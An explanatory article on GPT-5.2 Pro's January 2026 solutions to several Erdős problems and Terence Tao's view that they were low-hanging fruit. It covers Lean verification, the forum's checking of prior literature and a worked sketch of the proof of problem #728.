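# Terence Tao's "lowest hanging fruit" view of GPT-5.2's January 2026 Erdős results

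## What happened to the Erdős problems in January 2026?

In January 2026, users of OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2 Pro obtained proofs for several problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős and listed as open on the main website about his problems. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, helped assess the results. He thought they showed a real improvement in what the tools could do, but he placed the problems among the easiest and least studied on the list. News reports shortened his view to the phrase "lowest-hanging fruit".

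### Erdős and Bloom's list

Erdős, who died in 1996, worked mainly in number theory and in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging finite collections of things. He travelled for years at a time, staying with friends, and posed problems in papers and letters, often with a cash prize for the first solution. The prize could be a token $10 or $25, or thousands of dollars for a problem he thought important or hard, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026).

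Erdős's problems were scattered across a vast number of papers until 2023, when Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began collecting them for his own use on a website, erdosproblems.com. Bloom says on the site that he wants to collect the interesting questions, not every one. He includes a problem if Erdős put it on a published problem list or offered money for it, but not a passing "can this be improved?" after a technical lemma. He also rewrites many of the statements, because he often found Erdős's wording hard to follow, and asks readers to tell him if he has accidentally changed the content. In early 2026 the site held 1,179 problems and classified 483 of them, or 41 percent, as solved. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports these figures in a study led by Google DeepMind that ran an AI system on every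 problem then listed as open.

The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem* reports that Tao puts the spread in the problems' difficulty at "several orders of magnitude" on the public wiki page where he tracks AI work on them. One of the famous problems is Erdős's conjecture that every set of positive whole numbers whose reciprocals add up to infinity contains evenly spaced runs of numbers, such as 5, 11, 17, 23, of any length. Specialists had worked on it for decades and still had no proof in January 2026. By contrast, Feng and colleagues found that an offhand remark in a 1981 paper answers #1089. The two people who wrote the remark seem not to have known that they were settling a question of Erdős's.

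Soon after starting the site, Bloom wrote in a blog post that modern methods might clear up many of the obscure problems and leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems". He was thinking of human mathematicians with newer techniques than Erdős had.

On Bloom's site, "open" means that the site has no record of a solution. Bloom tells visitors, "Do not assume that an 'unsolved' problem is in fact unsolved". Feng and colleagues quote a rule of thumb that the label means at least one professional mathematician has looked online for a published solution and failed to find it. It doesn't mean that anyone has tried to solve the problem, which can stay on the list for decades without anybody spending an afternoon on it. Over 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, the site changed 111 problems from open to solved, and Quanta Magazine notes that some of those had had a solution for years.

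### The October 2025 episode

Language models were good at finding missing references before they were good at finding new proofs. One evening in October 2025, Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, was browsing the site and came across problem #339, which seemed too simple to still be open. He asked ChatGPT, and it pointed him to a paper with the answer. He then contacted Mark Sellke, a mathematician who had recently gone on leave to work for OpenAI. Together they used ChatGPT to find lost solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*.

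OpenAI announced the results as solutions to ten open problems, which caused controversy because other people had already solved all ten. GPT-5, the company's model at the time, had found the papers but had not produced the mathematics. This was still useful work, and by February 2026 AI tools had helped reclassify about 100 problems as solved, mostly through this kind of literature search. But the episode left people around the site wary of claims that AI had solved Erdős problems.

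Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at the University of Cambridge, and his friend Liam Price, who had studied some mathematics at college but left before finishing, spent December giving batches of Erdős problems to the newest models. Early on Christmas morning, Barreto posted a proof for #333, a question about sums of sets of whole numbers. He wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had resolved on its own and that no human had resolved before. A few hours later, another user pointed to a 1977 paper by Erdős that contained the answer. Barreto acknowledged the mistake, asked everyone on the site to put more effort into literature searches, and added that he had now "fallen for this twice".

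By the first days of January, the regulars had a fairly settled list of questions to ask about any new claim, not just whether it was correct.

### From prompt to proof

Most of the January solutions began with a person pasting a problem into GPT-5.2 Pro. Barreto and Price noticed that the model made little progress if they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they wrote prompts that made the problem seem easier than it was, which Barreto calls "gaslighting". Price would then give the model's solution to a fresh copy of the chatbot, ask it to find mistakes, and repeat the process until the argument seemed to hold. Other users did less. *OpenAI GPT 5.2 cracks Erdős math problem in 15 minutes* (Çelebi, 2026) reports that Neel Somani, a software engineer and former quantitative researcher, got a full solution to #397 after the model had worked for 15 minutes.

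The output at this stage is an argument in ordinary mathematical English. A language model can write a wrong argument as fluently as a right one, and the user may be unable to tell the difference. Price says he lacks the background to verify the arguments he gets.

Aristotle, an AI system made by the company Harmonic, tries to rewrite the informal argument in Lean, a programming language for mathematics in which a computer checks every step. In *Erdos problem #728 was solved more or less autonomously by AI*, a Hacker News discussion opened by the user cod1r, a Harmonic employee explained that if the English proof is correct, Aristotle has a good chance of translating it. It can also repair gaps as it translates. If it succeeds, the result is code that anyone can run through Lean on their own machine.

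A successful check is very strong evidence that a proof is correct. Lean accepts a proof only if each line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic, so an author can't get past a step by calling it "standard". Human graders sometimes disagree about whether such a step is acceptable. Feng and colleagues had five mathematicians grade one AI solution written in English. Four passed it and one refused because a single step cited "standard comparison theorems", and they could not settle the disagreement by debate.

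But the check covers only the statement that somebody typed in. Take #728, the best known of the January problems. Google DeepMind keeps a public collection of open conjectures written in Lean, and Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 728* gives the formal version. In words: take any sufficiently small number ε and any two constants 0 < C < C′. Are there whole numbers a, b and n, with a and b both larger than εn, such that

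a! · b! divides n! · (a + b − n)!

and such that a + b − n lies between C log n and C′ log n? (The exclamation mark is the factorial: 4! = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1.) A note beneath it warns that Bloom's site was at the time displaying a version without the last condition, and that this version is trivial. Lean would happily certify a proof of the trivial version. The certificate would be genuine, and worthless as an answer to Erdős.

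Something similar had happened a few weeks earlier. At the end of November 2025, Aristotle proved #124 in Lean by itself. Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, asked on the Lean community's chat whether this was a big deal. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that before everyone went crazy, someone who knew the problem should confirm that the formal statement was correct. Erdős had stated the problem in three papers but left out a key condition in two of them. Without that condition, the problem follows from a known theorem, and Aristotle had proved this weaker version.

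Axioms are another loophole. Lean lets an author declare any statement to be an axiom and then accepts it without proof, so a file that relies on an unjustified axiom will still pass. One command prints every axiom a proof relies on, and ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three standard ones, so an extra axiom is easy to spot, but somebody has to run the command and read the output.

A Lean check also doesn't show that a result is new, since a proof of a theorem from 1936 can pass it too. For Feng and colleagues, searching for earlier solutions took more time and effort than any other part of the project, including checking the mathematics. At one point they believed they had nine new autonomous solutions. They ended with four, and every cut came from sorting out the literature rather than from an error in a proof.

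Users of the forum on Bloom's site did the work that Lean cannot do. Under each claimed solution, they argued about what Erdős had meant and looked for older papers. Bloom had added the comment function in August 2025, and its users included professors, students, and a man with a day job in customer service who became one of the most active contributors. On #728, they decided that Barreto's first submission answered only one reading of a vague question, and they counted it as a partial result until he proved the version they had agreed on. A user known as KoishiChan, who had often found older solutions to problems that AI was thought to have solved, then searched the literature on #728. Sothanaphan (2026) reports in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, a write-up of the Lean proof for human readers, that this search found no earlier solution.

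### The results

The table lists the results connected with GPT-5.2 from Christmas to the end of January. It also includes #543 and #652, which Feng and colleagues count among the autonomous results that other people obtained in the weeks after Google DeepMind's December run. "Autonomous" means that the mathematical ideas came from the AI, while people prompted it, copied text between systems and checked the outcome. The statuses are as of 5 February 2026, by which time several had changed.

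| Problem | Date | People and tools | Status on 5 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| #333 | 25 December | Barreto and Price; GPT-5.2 Pro | Already solved, in a 1977 paper by Erdős |
| #728 | 4–6 January | Barreto and Price; GPT-5.2 Pro, Aristotle | Autonomous; no earlier solution found |
| #729 | 10 January | Barreto and others; GPT-5.2 Pro | Autonomous; a variation on the #728 argument also proves it |
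| #397 | 10–11 January | Somani; GPT-5.2 Pro, Aristotle | Rediscovery; close to a 2012 Chinese olympiad-selection problem |
| #401 | 11 January | Barreto and others; GPT-5.2 Pro | Autonomous; a variation on the #728 argument also proves it |
| #205 | January | Barreto and others; GPT-5.2 Pro | Autonomous; similar in spirit to a heuristic already posted on the site |
| #281 | January | GPT-5.2 Pro | Autonomous, by a new argument, but the result was already in the literature |
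| #543 | By early February | Users outside Google DeepMind | Autonomous |
| #652 | By early February | Google DeepMind's system in December, others later | Autonomous; follows at once from published results |

The table's nine rows overstate how much separate mathematics there was. Problems #728, #729 and #401 are closely related, and Sothanaphan derives all three from one theorem. Two of the other problems turned out to have been solved already, and #281 got a new proof of a known result. Feng and colleagues describe their classification as an upper bound on novelty, because somebody may still find an older proof. In February, Scientific American reported "at least two" original proofs with little human input, which is compatible with the table but gives a rather different impression.

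Between 2 and 9 December, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a research agent built on its Gemini model, on 700 open problems. Aletheia identified #333 as solved before Barreto posted his proof, and it found the same simple counterexample to #397 that GPT-5.2 Pro found a month later. The team was holding back its results while it checked the literature, and it has since said that it is content to cede priority on #397.

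### Tao's part in it

Reports at the time tended to present Tao as the man who verified the proofs. eWeek's *GPT-5.2 Just Solved a 30-Year Math Problem*, for instance, describes GPT-5.2 generating the proof of #397, Aristotle formalizing it and Tao having "accepted" it. This is a bit misleading. Where a Lean proof existed, Lean had checked that it was correct, so Tao's approval could add nothing on that point. There was also no formal procedure for Tao to accept proofs, and the site belongs to Bloom.

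Tao was one of several mathematicians who took part in the forum discussions, though a conspicuous one. He observed that the method used on #728 proves more than the stated result, since the gap a + b − n can be far larger than a multiple of log n. Sothanaphan also credits him with further ideas and with finding additional literature. Tao went through the reasoning on #281 and said that earlier language models would almost certainly have made mistakes in the delicate steps.

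Tao also gave a judgement on autonomy. During the discussion of #728, some people believed that the decisive second proof had relied on a mathematical hint from a human. Barreto said that it had not, and Tao vouched for the result as autonomous, which helped to settle the matter. A respected outsider's opinion counts for more on this question than on the proof itself, because no program can check autonomy. The evidence for it is chat records and the honesty of whoever typed the prompts. Tao's announcement was careful on the points that Lean cannot check. He wrote that AI had solved #728 "more or less autonomously", after feedback on a first attempt, in the spirit of the problem as the forum had reconstructed it, and without a known precedent "to the best of our knowledge".

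Finally, Tao maintained the wiki he had started, which sorted AI contributions by how much the AI had done and whether earlier solutions existed, and he moved entries when new information emerged. The clearest case is #281, which he first put in the wiki's top section and called perhaps the most unambiguous example so far of an AI solution without a precedent. Someone on the forum then checked some references, and the result turned out to follow from work Erdős had published with Harold Davenport in 1936, so Tao moved the problem down to the next section.

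## What did Tao say, and what did he mean by it?

Tao called some Erdős problems low-hanging fruit, but his wording is milder than the version in the news. On his wiki, he describes the problems as ranging from a core of very interesting and extremely difficult ones to a "long tail" of under-explored ones. He writes that many in the long tail are "low hanging fruit" (his quotation marks) that are very well suited to current AI tools.

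The word "lowest" comes from The Neuron, an AI newsletter. On 12 January its lead writer, Grant Harvey, wrote that Tao "emphasizes these are 'lowest-hanging fruit'", which Harvey explained as problems that standard techniques can solve. eWeek, a sister publication, reprinted the piece. Harvey gives no source for the quotation, and "lowest" is known only from press reports. Tao may have used it in a comment on Bloom's forum, where he was one of the most prolific contributors.

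The two versions are also about different problems. Tao's sentence on the wiki is about a large class of problems, most of them still unsolved, while Harvey's is about #728, #729 and #397, which GPT-5.2 Pro had just solved. Many problems in the tail could be easy without these three being among them. But Tao placed the solved problems near the easy end in other posts, so Harvey's version is a fair summary of his view, though it leaves out nearly all of the reasoning.

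### Problem #124 and the missing condition

Tao was already using the fruit metaphor in November 2025. After Aristotle's proof of #124, he wrote on the social network Mastodon that there was now "yet another category of low-hanging fruit" within reach of automated tools: problems that a flaw in their wording makes unexpectedly easy. (The earlier category was presumably problems with a forgotten solution in the literature, which ChatGPT had been turning up since October.)

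The mathematics of #124 is simple enough to follow in full, and it shows how one missing condition can turn a research question into an exercise. Choose several different whole numbers, each at least 3, and call them bases. For every power of every base, mint one coin of that value. The bases 3, 4 and 7 give the coins 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, then 1, 4, 16, 64 and so on, then 1, 7, 49, 343 and so on. The problem requires the bases d₁, d₂, …, dᵣ to satisfy

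1/(d₁ − 1) + 1/(d₂ − 1) + … + 1/(dᵣ − 1) ≥ 1,

which keeps the coins from being too sparse. For 3, 4 and 7 the sum is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6, exactly 1. Which amounts can someone pay exactly, using each coin at most once?

In a 1996 paper with Burr, Graham and Li, Erdős asked a hard version of this question. If we keep only the powers from some chosen exponent upwards, which removes the small coins, including all the 1s, can we still pay every sufficiently large amount? Here the bases must have no common factor, because otherwise every remaining coin, and so every total, would be a multiple of that factor.

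In 1997 Erdős asked the question again in two problem collections, but left out the step of throwing away the small coins. With the 1s still available, a known theorem called Brown's criterion settles it. If the coins are ordered from smallest to largest, the first is 1, and each later coin is worth at most 1 more than all the coins before it combined, then the coins can make every whole amount. This works because if the coins so far cover every amount from 0 to T, and the next coin is worth at most T + 1, adding it extends the range without leaving a gap.

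A short calculation shows that the coins in #124 pass this test. Let x be the next coin in the line. For a base d, the coins smaller than x are 1, d, d², up to some dᵐ, and they add up to (dᵐ⁺¹ − 1)/(d − 1). Since dᵐ⁺¹ is at least x, that total is at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). By the condition on the reciprocals, the totals for all the bases add up to at least x − 1, so x exceeds their sum by at most 1, as the test requires.

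The argument fails without the 1s. The smallest coins for 3, 4 and 7 are then 3, 4, 7 and 9, and no combination of them makes 5, 6 or 8. The hard part of the original problem is showing that such gaps eventually stop, which Aristotle's proof doesn't do.

Bloom made much the same assessment in the discussion Nguyễn had started. He judged the solved version about as hard as a mathematics competition problem, and admitted that he had never tried it himself, "just writing it on the site and then moving on". He also speculated that Erdős might have known the easy argument and miswritten the problem in 1997. But he thought it strange that the 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy argument, and took this as weak evidence that all four authors had overlooked it.

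A participant in the forum thread on #124 remembered seeing the problem before and thinking about it briefly, without noticing the connection that made it easy.

### The January milestone

Tao announced the #728 result in a five-part thread on Mastodon. He called it a milestone and "a demonstration of the genuine increase in capability of these tools in recent months". In the same post he placed it alongside other recent cases of AI applying existing methods to Erdős problems, and noted that in most of them someone had later found a solution in the literature.

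He also offered a reason why #728 had no such history. Erdős had misformulated the problem, and users of the site had reconstructed a version in the intended spirit only in the previous few months. Until then, there had hardly been a proper problem to solve. This neglect differs slightly from that of problems in the wiki's long tail, which may be clearly stated but obscure.

Most of Tao's thread is about the new ability to write and rewrite explanations of the proof, which he said he found more interesting than the solution itself. Several people on the forum had used different AI tools to turn the Lean code back into ordinary language, fill in gaps and connect the argument to earlier research. The Decoder reports that Tao found one version "still somewhat clunky and 'AI' in feel" but readable enough to convey the main ideas. After a few more rounds of rewriting, he thought the text was in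 the "ballpark of an acceptable standard for a research paper".

Tao's interest in this makes sense given how mathematicians write. A readable manuscript takes so long to produce that they usually make only small repairs afterward, such as a new proof of one lemma after a referee's complaint. They avoid reorganizing the whole paper because it is a lot of work and can introduce new errors. If AI can redraft the text quickly and Lean can check the argument, a reader can have a version made at whatever level of detail suits them. Tao still wanted one official paper for the result, with people writing its most essential parts.

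Tao treated the result as a real advance in the tools, on a problem of modest depth. He didn't dwell on the proof, as he might have if he had thought GPT-5.2 Pro had solved a deep problem. Some people who shared the thread evidently repeated only half of his view, because he later added a note saying that people had quoted parts of the thread out of context and directing readers to the caveats on his wiki.

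### The trade-off between autonomy and difficulty

By mid-January, Tao thought there were enough cases to look for general trends, though there still weren't many. Slashdot's *AI Models Are Starting To Crack High-Level Math Problems*, an excerpt from a TechCrunch report, says his wiki listed eight problems on which AI had made meaningful autonomous progress and six more on which it had found and extended earlier research.

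The trend that Tao saw was a trade-off. The more of the work AI had done, the less difficult or novel the solution tended to be. He described four levels:

1. AI alone finds a short solution that largely follows a standard technique. In many of these cases, though not all, the literature turns out to contain a very similar result with a similar proof.
2. AI modifies an existing solution, which may itself have come from a person or from AI. It might turn a partial solution into a full one, or optimize the parameters of the proof.
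3. People and AI tools work together in a complex exchange, in which AI supplies crucial calculations or proves key steps. Together they reach a moderately complicated and novel solution.
4. People write a difficult research paper by mostly traditional means, and use AI for secondary tasks such as code, numerical work, references and pictures.

"Standard technique" describes how most mathematical work begins, though it can sound like a dismissal. In the March 2026 interview *Terence Tao*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked how much progress existing methods alone could bring. Tao replied that when mathematicians take up a new problem, they first try the methods that have worked on similar problems, one by one. Sometimes one works, and the result is still worth publishing if the question was important.

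Tao said that for most papers in the top journals, existing methods get mathematicians perhaps 80 percent of the way, and they have to invent something for the rest. He thought AI had become really good at trying the standard methods, often with fewer mistakes than people make. But he hadn't yet seen it find a way forward once all of those had failed. It could suggest things at random, but following up the suggestions often took him more time than it saved.

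Tao's own way of working was largely traditional at the time. He told Patel that his papers now contained far more code and plots because AI made these so easy to produce, but that he still solved the hardest part of a problem with pen and paper.

Tao thought the trade-off was partly a selection effect, not just a measure of what AI can and can't do. An autonomous workflow needs very little human time per problem, so people can run it on hundreds of problems at once, which suits it to the long tail of obscure problems, many of which have straightforward solutions. An expert who plans to spend weeks working with AI on one problem will choose an interesting one, and interesting problems tend to be harder. The autonomous solutions would therefore look easier on average even if autonomous AI and human–AI teams were equally capable.

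The word "partly" leaves room for a real limit on the tools as well. A systematic sweep can help to separate that limit from the selection effect, because when someone applies the same tool to every open problem, the choice of problems can't explain where the successes fall. Tao (2026) discussed such a sweep, by Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven, in a post on 17 January. The success rate was only a percentage point or two, and he described the successes as "overwhelmingly concentrated near the easy end of the difficulty spectrum". He wrote that they were "not yet a harbinger" that the median Erdős problem was anywhere within reach. So the selection effect was real, but the tools of January 2026 also had a limit well below the difficulty of the median problem.

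### The caveats on the wiki

Tao wrote the caveats for people who might draw conclusions about AI from the wiki's list of successes. In the one with the fruit metaphor, he warns against treating "an Erdős problem" as a unit of difficulty. The problems vary in difficulty by several orders of magnitude, so readers can learn very little from a count of solved problems without knowing which ones they were.

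In the same caveat, Tao adds that without a literature review by an expert, it is hard to tell in advance which problems belong to the core and which to the tail. News reports mostly left this out. It means that nobody could have given GPT-5.2 Pro a list of the easy problems. Finding them among several hundred open problems was part of what the AI users achieved, and no mathematician had cared enough to do it by hand.

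Another caveat is that a problem Erdős posed 50 years ago hasn't necessarily "resisted all human efforts" for 50 years, since a problem can be open without anyone having tried to solve it. In November, Bloom had objected to the same inference about #124, which some people had described as open for 30 years.

Tao also warns that an apparently new solution may turn out to be a rediscovery, as he had found with #281.

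The caveat about reporting bias is meant to stop readers from working out a success rate from successes alone. In his 17 January post, Tao explained that people and companies have little incentive to report that their AI tool made no progress on a problem, and that such reports are less likely to go viral than successes. The public therefore sees a highly skewed sample. He praised Ivanisvili and Mars Seven for recording the failures too.

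Finally, Tao points out that an AI solution may lack the context that normally comes with a human one. Someone who solves a problem by hand has usually read what others tried, and their paper explains how the new argument relates to that work and what else the method might prove. A proof can be correct without including any of this. It emerged only after Tao's thread that the methods used for #728 closely resembled those of a 2014 paper by the number theorist Carl Pomerance, and Tao added a note about it in March.

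This caveat means that a correct answer shouldn't be counted as equivalent to a research paper. For Tao, solving the problem is often the less important part. He told Patel that in mathematics a problem is "kind of a proxy for measuring progress", and that people build their sense of what is true and what is provable by working on it. Somebody can still add the missing context afterwards. Wouter van Doorn, the forum regular who works in customer service, told Quanta Magazine that he takes an idea from a language model, digests it, and tries to simplify and generalize it. He thinks the resulting proofs are easier to read than ChatGPT's.

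### Half a day of an expert's time

In January Tao described the solved problems as easy without saying how easy. In February he told The Atlantic that an expert who spent half a day on these problems would have found the autonomous solutions.

That description is more useful than the fruit metaphor because it measures difficulty by an expert's effort. A problem that takes an expert half a day is far harder than a school exercise. Most people with a mathematics degree couldn't have solved #728 in half a day, or perhaps at all. But professional mathematicians routinely spend months or years on a research problem, so half a day is very little time by their standards.

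Tao also made this estimate after seeing the solutions. Nobody timed experts on untouched problems from the tail. Proofs nearly always look easier once they are written down, and the forum participant had thought about #124 without spotting the answer, which is a small warning about how far hindsight can mislead. The estimate is probably right for an argument as short as the one for #124, but for the longer arguments, whether it holds depends a good deal on which expert one imagines.

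Tao's descriptions of the solutions differ slightly. In January he wrote of solutions that largely follow a standard technique. In March he told Patel that a typical AI solution combined "one obscure technique", known to few people, with an already published result. A technique can be standard for 20 specialists and obscure to everyone else, so the two descriptions are compatible, but only if the expert with half a day to spare is one of the 20. A very good mathematician from a neighbouring field might have needed much longer. A language model's training data includes papers from both fields, which gives it an advantage on this kind of problem.

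Patel brought up low-hanging fruit in that interview, asking whether AI had now picked it all, and Tao said, "It does seem so." Tao then offered a different picture, a mountain range in the dark with walls three, six and fifteen feet high and some cliffs a mile high, where nobody can see which is which. People climb slowly, leaving markers and looking for partial routes. In this picture, the AI tools are like machines that can jump two metres into the air, higher than any human. They sometimes jump in the wrong direction or crash, but they can reach the tops of the lowest walls.

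The picture of machines jumping walls gives AI more credit than the fruit metaphor does, because anyone can pick low-hanging fruit but no human can jump two metres straight up. A person who had been told that a six-foot wall was one of the low ones could still climb it, and that climb corresponds roughly to the half day of work. The picture also includes a weakness that the fruit metaphor leaves out. The machines either clear a wall or fail, and Tao said they had been really bad at making partial progress that someone else could build on.

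### What the claim amounts to

Tao was comparing the solved problems with the others on Bloom's list, not with mathematical questions in general. Even the easiest Erdős problems may be respectable by other standards. Kevin Buzzard had made a related point about #124 in November, before anyone had worked out which version Aristotle had solved. He thought that solving even an Erdős problem that few people had considered was "definitely a bigger deal" than solving a random question from an obscure paper, which perhaps nobody but its author had ever thought about.

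Tao's view is also that such easy problems were still open because mathematicians had neglected them. He told Patel that almost all of the roughly 50 problems that AI had helped to solve by March had "basically no literature". Erdős had posed them once or twice, and nobody had published anything further.

That is strong evidence against decades of serious effort, because serious effort usually leaves partial results. It is weaker evidence that nobody had tried at all. Tao allowed that some people might have tried casually, failed, and never written it up. Mathematicians, like AI companies, have little reason to announce failed attempts, so the reporting bias Tao complained of in AI results also affects the human record. If many experts had spent an afternoon on #728 and got nowhere, the estimate of half a day would look too low, but there is no way to find out how many did.

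People on both sides of the argument about AI read more into the phrase than Tao meant. He didn't suggest that the proofs were wrong, copied or worthless. A solution can follow a known method without being a copy of an earlier solution, and he had said that no earlier solution to #728 was known. In the same post where he put the success rate at one or two percent, he called the resulting set of AI contributions "impressively large (and non-trivial)", since even a low rate adds up over more than 600 open problems.

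He also set no permanent limit on what AI could solve. His January statements were about "current" tools and what was "not yet" in reach. By March the purely autonomous solutions had stopped coming, and he described the burst of them as a one-off. Even so, he told Patel that the next big advance in the models might bring a few more problems within reach.

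## How hard was problem #728?

Tao's view, and his later estimate of half a day, are easiest to test on #728. The proof is short enough to follow from start to finish, nobody has found an earlier solution, and the mathematician who wrote the closest existing paper produced his own version of the proof within the month.

### From 4 to 6 January

On 4 January Barreto announced that he had a Lean proof. Aristotle had fixed what The Decoder calls minor errors in GPT-5.2 Pro's argument. The proof was not in doubt, but forum members had concerns about the question.

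Erdős posed the problem in a 1975 paper with Ronald Graham, Imre Ruzsa and Ernst Straus: if a! · b! divides n! · (a + b − n)!, how large can the gap a + b − n be? Taken literally, the question has a trivial answer. If a = n, the gap is b and both products equal n! · b!, so the division always works and the gap can be as large as anyone likes. Requiring a and b to be larger than εn doesn't rule this out. Erdős presumably wanted something else, but it wasn't clear what.

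After the forum had counted this proof as a partial result and agreed on what the problem should be, Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro on 5 January whether its argument could be upgraded to that version. The answer was yes, and on 6 January Aristotle produced a second Lean proof from the new response. The same day Boris Alexeev, another participant, ran Aristotle on that proof to simplify it. Sothanaphan based his write-up on the simplified proof.

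Barreto says the second prompt contained no mathematical hint from a human. But people did help GPT-5.2 Pro by giving it a precise problem to solve. KoishiChan's failure to find an earlier solution is also weaker evidence that the problem was hard than it sounds, because the problem had no clear statement until shortly before then.

### The theorem

The second proof establishes the following. Take any constants 0 < C₁ < C₂ and any ε between 0 and 1/2. Then there are infinitely many triples of whole numbers a, b and n, with a and b both between εn and (1 − ε)n, such that

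a! · b! divides n! · (a + b − n)!

and

C₁ log n < a + b − n < C₂ log n.

The logarithm is natural, so for n near 10¹⁰⁰ it is about 230, and the gap is tiny compared with n. The upper limit on a and b excludes the trivial solution a = n.

The proof considers only triples of one special shape: n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k. The gap is then k. Both a and b lie very close to n/2, so the condition with ε takes care of itself. The divisibility becomes

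(m + k)! · m! divides (2m)! · k!

and dividing both sides by m! · m! · k! turns this into

C(m + k, k) divides C(2m, m),

where C(N, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from N. The number C(2m, m) is the middle binomial coefficient, the largest entry in its row of Pascal's triangle.

The substitution GPT-5.2 Pro tried did not take much imagination. The 1975 paper is about the prime factors of middle binomial coefficients. In *Divisibility Properties of Certain Factorials* (1966), Chidambaraswamy recalls that Erdős asked readers of the *American Mathematical Monthly* in May 1947 whether, for a fixed c, x! · (x + c)! divides (2x)! for infinitely many x. Erdős's question uses the same substitution, without the factor k!.

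### Counting carries

Some small cases with k = 2 show what can go wrong.

| m | C(m + 2, 2) | C(2m, m) | Does the first divide the second? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 70 | No |
| 5 | 21 | 252 | Yes, 12 times |
| 6 | 28 | 924 | Yes, 33 times |
| 7 | 36 | 3,432 | No |
| 8 | 45 | 12,870 | Yes, 286 times |

The case m = 4 fails because 3 divides 15 but not 70. Ernst Kummer proved in 1852 that the number of times a prime p divides C(2m, m) equals the number of carries when you add m to itself in base p. In base 3, the number 4 is written 11, and 11 + 11 = 22 with no carries, so 3 doesn't divide 70. The number 5 is written 12, and 12 + 12 = 101 with a carry from each digit, so 3 divides 252 exactly twice (252 = 3² × 28).

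Pomerance, in *Divisors of the Middle Binomial Coefficient*, a 2015 article in the *Monthly* (Tao dates it to 2014), derives Kummer's theorem in a few lines. The number of factors p in m! is ⌊m/p⌋ + ⌊m/p²⌋ + ⌊m/p³⌋ and so on, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. So the number of factors p in C(2m, m) is the sum of the terms

⌊2m/pʲ⌋ − 2⌊m/pʲ⌋

for j = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each term is 1 if the remainder of m after division by pʲ is at least half of pʲ, and otherwise 0. But that remainder is just the number formed by the last j digits of m in base p, and it is at least half of pʲ exactly when doubling those digits causes a carry into the next place.

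Kummer's theorem deals with C(2m, m). The other number, C(m + k, k), is the product (m + 1)(m + 2)…(m + k) divided by k!. One of the k numbers in this product has at least as many factors p as any other. For each power of p that divides it, the remaining numbers include no more multiples than the numbers from 1 to k do, so k! cancels all their factors p. C(m + k, k) therefore has at most as many factors p as that one number.

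So it is enough to find an m such that, for every prime p, adding m to itself in base p produces at least as many carries as the number of times p divides any one of m + 1, …, m + k.

The case m = 4 fails because m + 2 = 6 contains one factor of 3 and doubling 4 in base 3 produces no carries. The case m = 7 fails because m + 2 = 9 contains two factors of 3 and doubling 7 (21 in base 3) produces only one carry. A suitable m therefore needs plenty of carries and no unusually high prime power dividing the numbers just after it.

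Primes larger than 2k always pass the test. Suppose pᴶ divides m + i for some i from 1 to k. Then m + i ends in J zeros in base p, so m ends in J − 1 digits equal to p − 1, followed by a last digit of p − i. These J digits are all more than half of p, so each produces a carry when m is doubled, giving the J carries the test requires. For example, if m = 5, k = 2 and p = 7, then m + 2 is 7, and m is the single digit 5 in base 7, which carries when doubled.

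### Why a suitable m exists

For the remaining primes, those up to 2k, the proof uses probability. When m is doubled in base p, every digit of at least p/2 produces a carry. Half of all digits are that large in base 2 and a third in base 3, and the share approaches a half in larger prime bases. A typical m therefore has many carries in every small base.

For a typical m, the required inequality holds by a wide margin. If m is near 10¹⁰⁰, for example, then k = 230 is roughly log m. In base 2, m has 333 digits, and usually about 166 of them are 1s. The next 230 numbers always include a multiple of 2⁷, but they would have to include a multiple of something like 2¹⁶⁷ for the inequality to fail. The margin is smallest for the primes near 2k = 460. In base 457, m has 38 digits, of which about 18 force a carry, while at most one of the 230 numbers is a multiple of 457.

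Sothanaphan turns this into a proof by letting m run through the whole numbers from M to 2M and setting k to c log M, rounded down, for some c between C₁ and C₂. For each prime p up to 2k, the proof then bounds the counts of two kinds of bad m.

1. Some m have too few carries. The proof looks only at the lowest L digits of m, with L chosen so that pᴸ is at most M⁰·⁹. As m runs from M to 2M, these digits run almost evenly through all possible combinations, so they behave like L independent rolls of a p-sided die. Let μ be the expected number of large digits. The Chernoff bound, a standard estimate for repeated independent trials, says that the chance of getting no more than μ/2 of them is at most e^(−μ/8).
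2. Some m have an unusually high power of p just after them. Let pᴶ be the largest power of p not exceeding k. The proof rules out any m for which one of the next k numbers is a multiple of p^(J+t), where t is about 10 log log M. For each of the k positions, only about one m in p^(J+t) is bad, so the share of bad m is at most about p^(1−t).

For large M, μ/2 is bigger than J + t, so an m that avoids both problems passes the test for p.

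The same m has to pass for all the small primes. The proof uses the union bound, by which the chance of at least one of several bad events is no more than the sum of their chances. There are fewer than 2k primes to consider, and k is a constant times log M. Since μ is at least about 0.3 log M/log log M, e^(−μ/8) shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/log M, and 2ᵗ is close to (log M)⁷ or larger. The sum therefore tends to zero, and for large M most numbers between M and 2M are suitable. Since n = 2m, log n differs from log M by at most log 4, so the gap k is between C₁ log n and C₂ log n.

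These estimates are loose. When k is near log m, they work only once m has a few thousand digits, although the rough count above suggests that much smaller m usually work too. The proof only has to produce infinitely many triples, so missing the smaller values of m doesn't matter.

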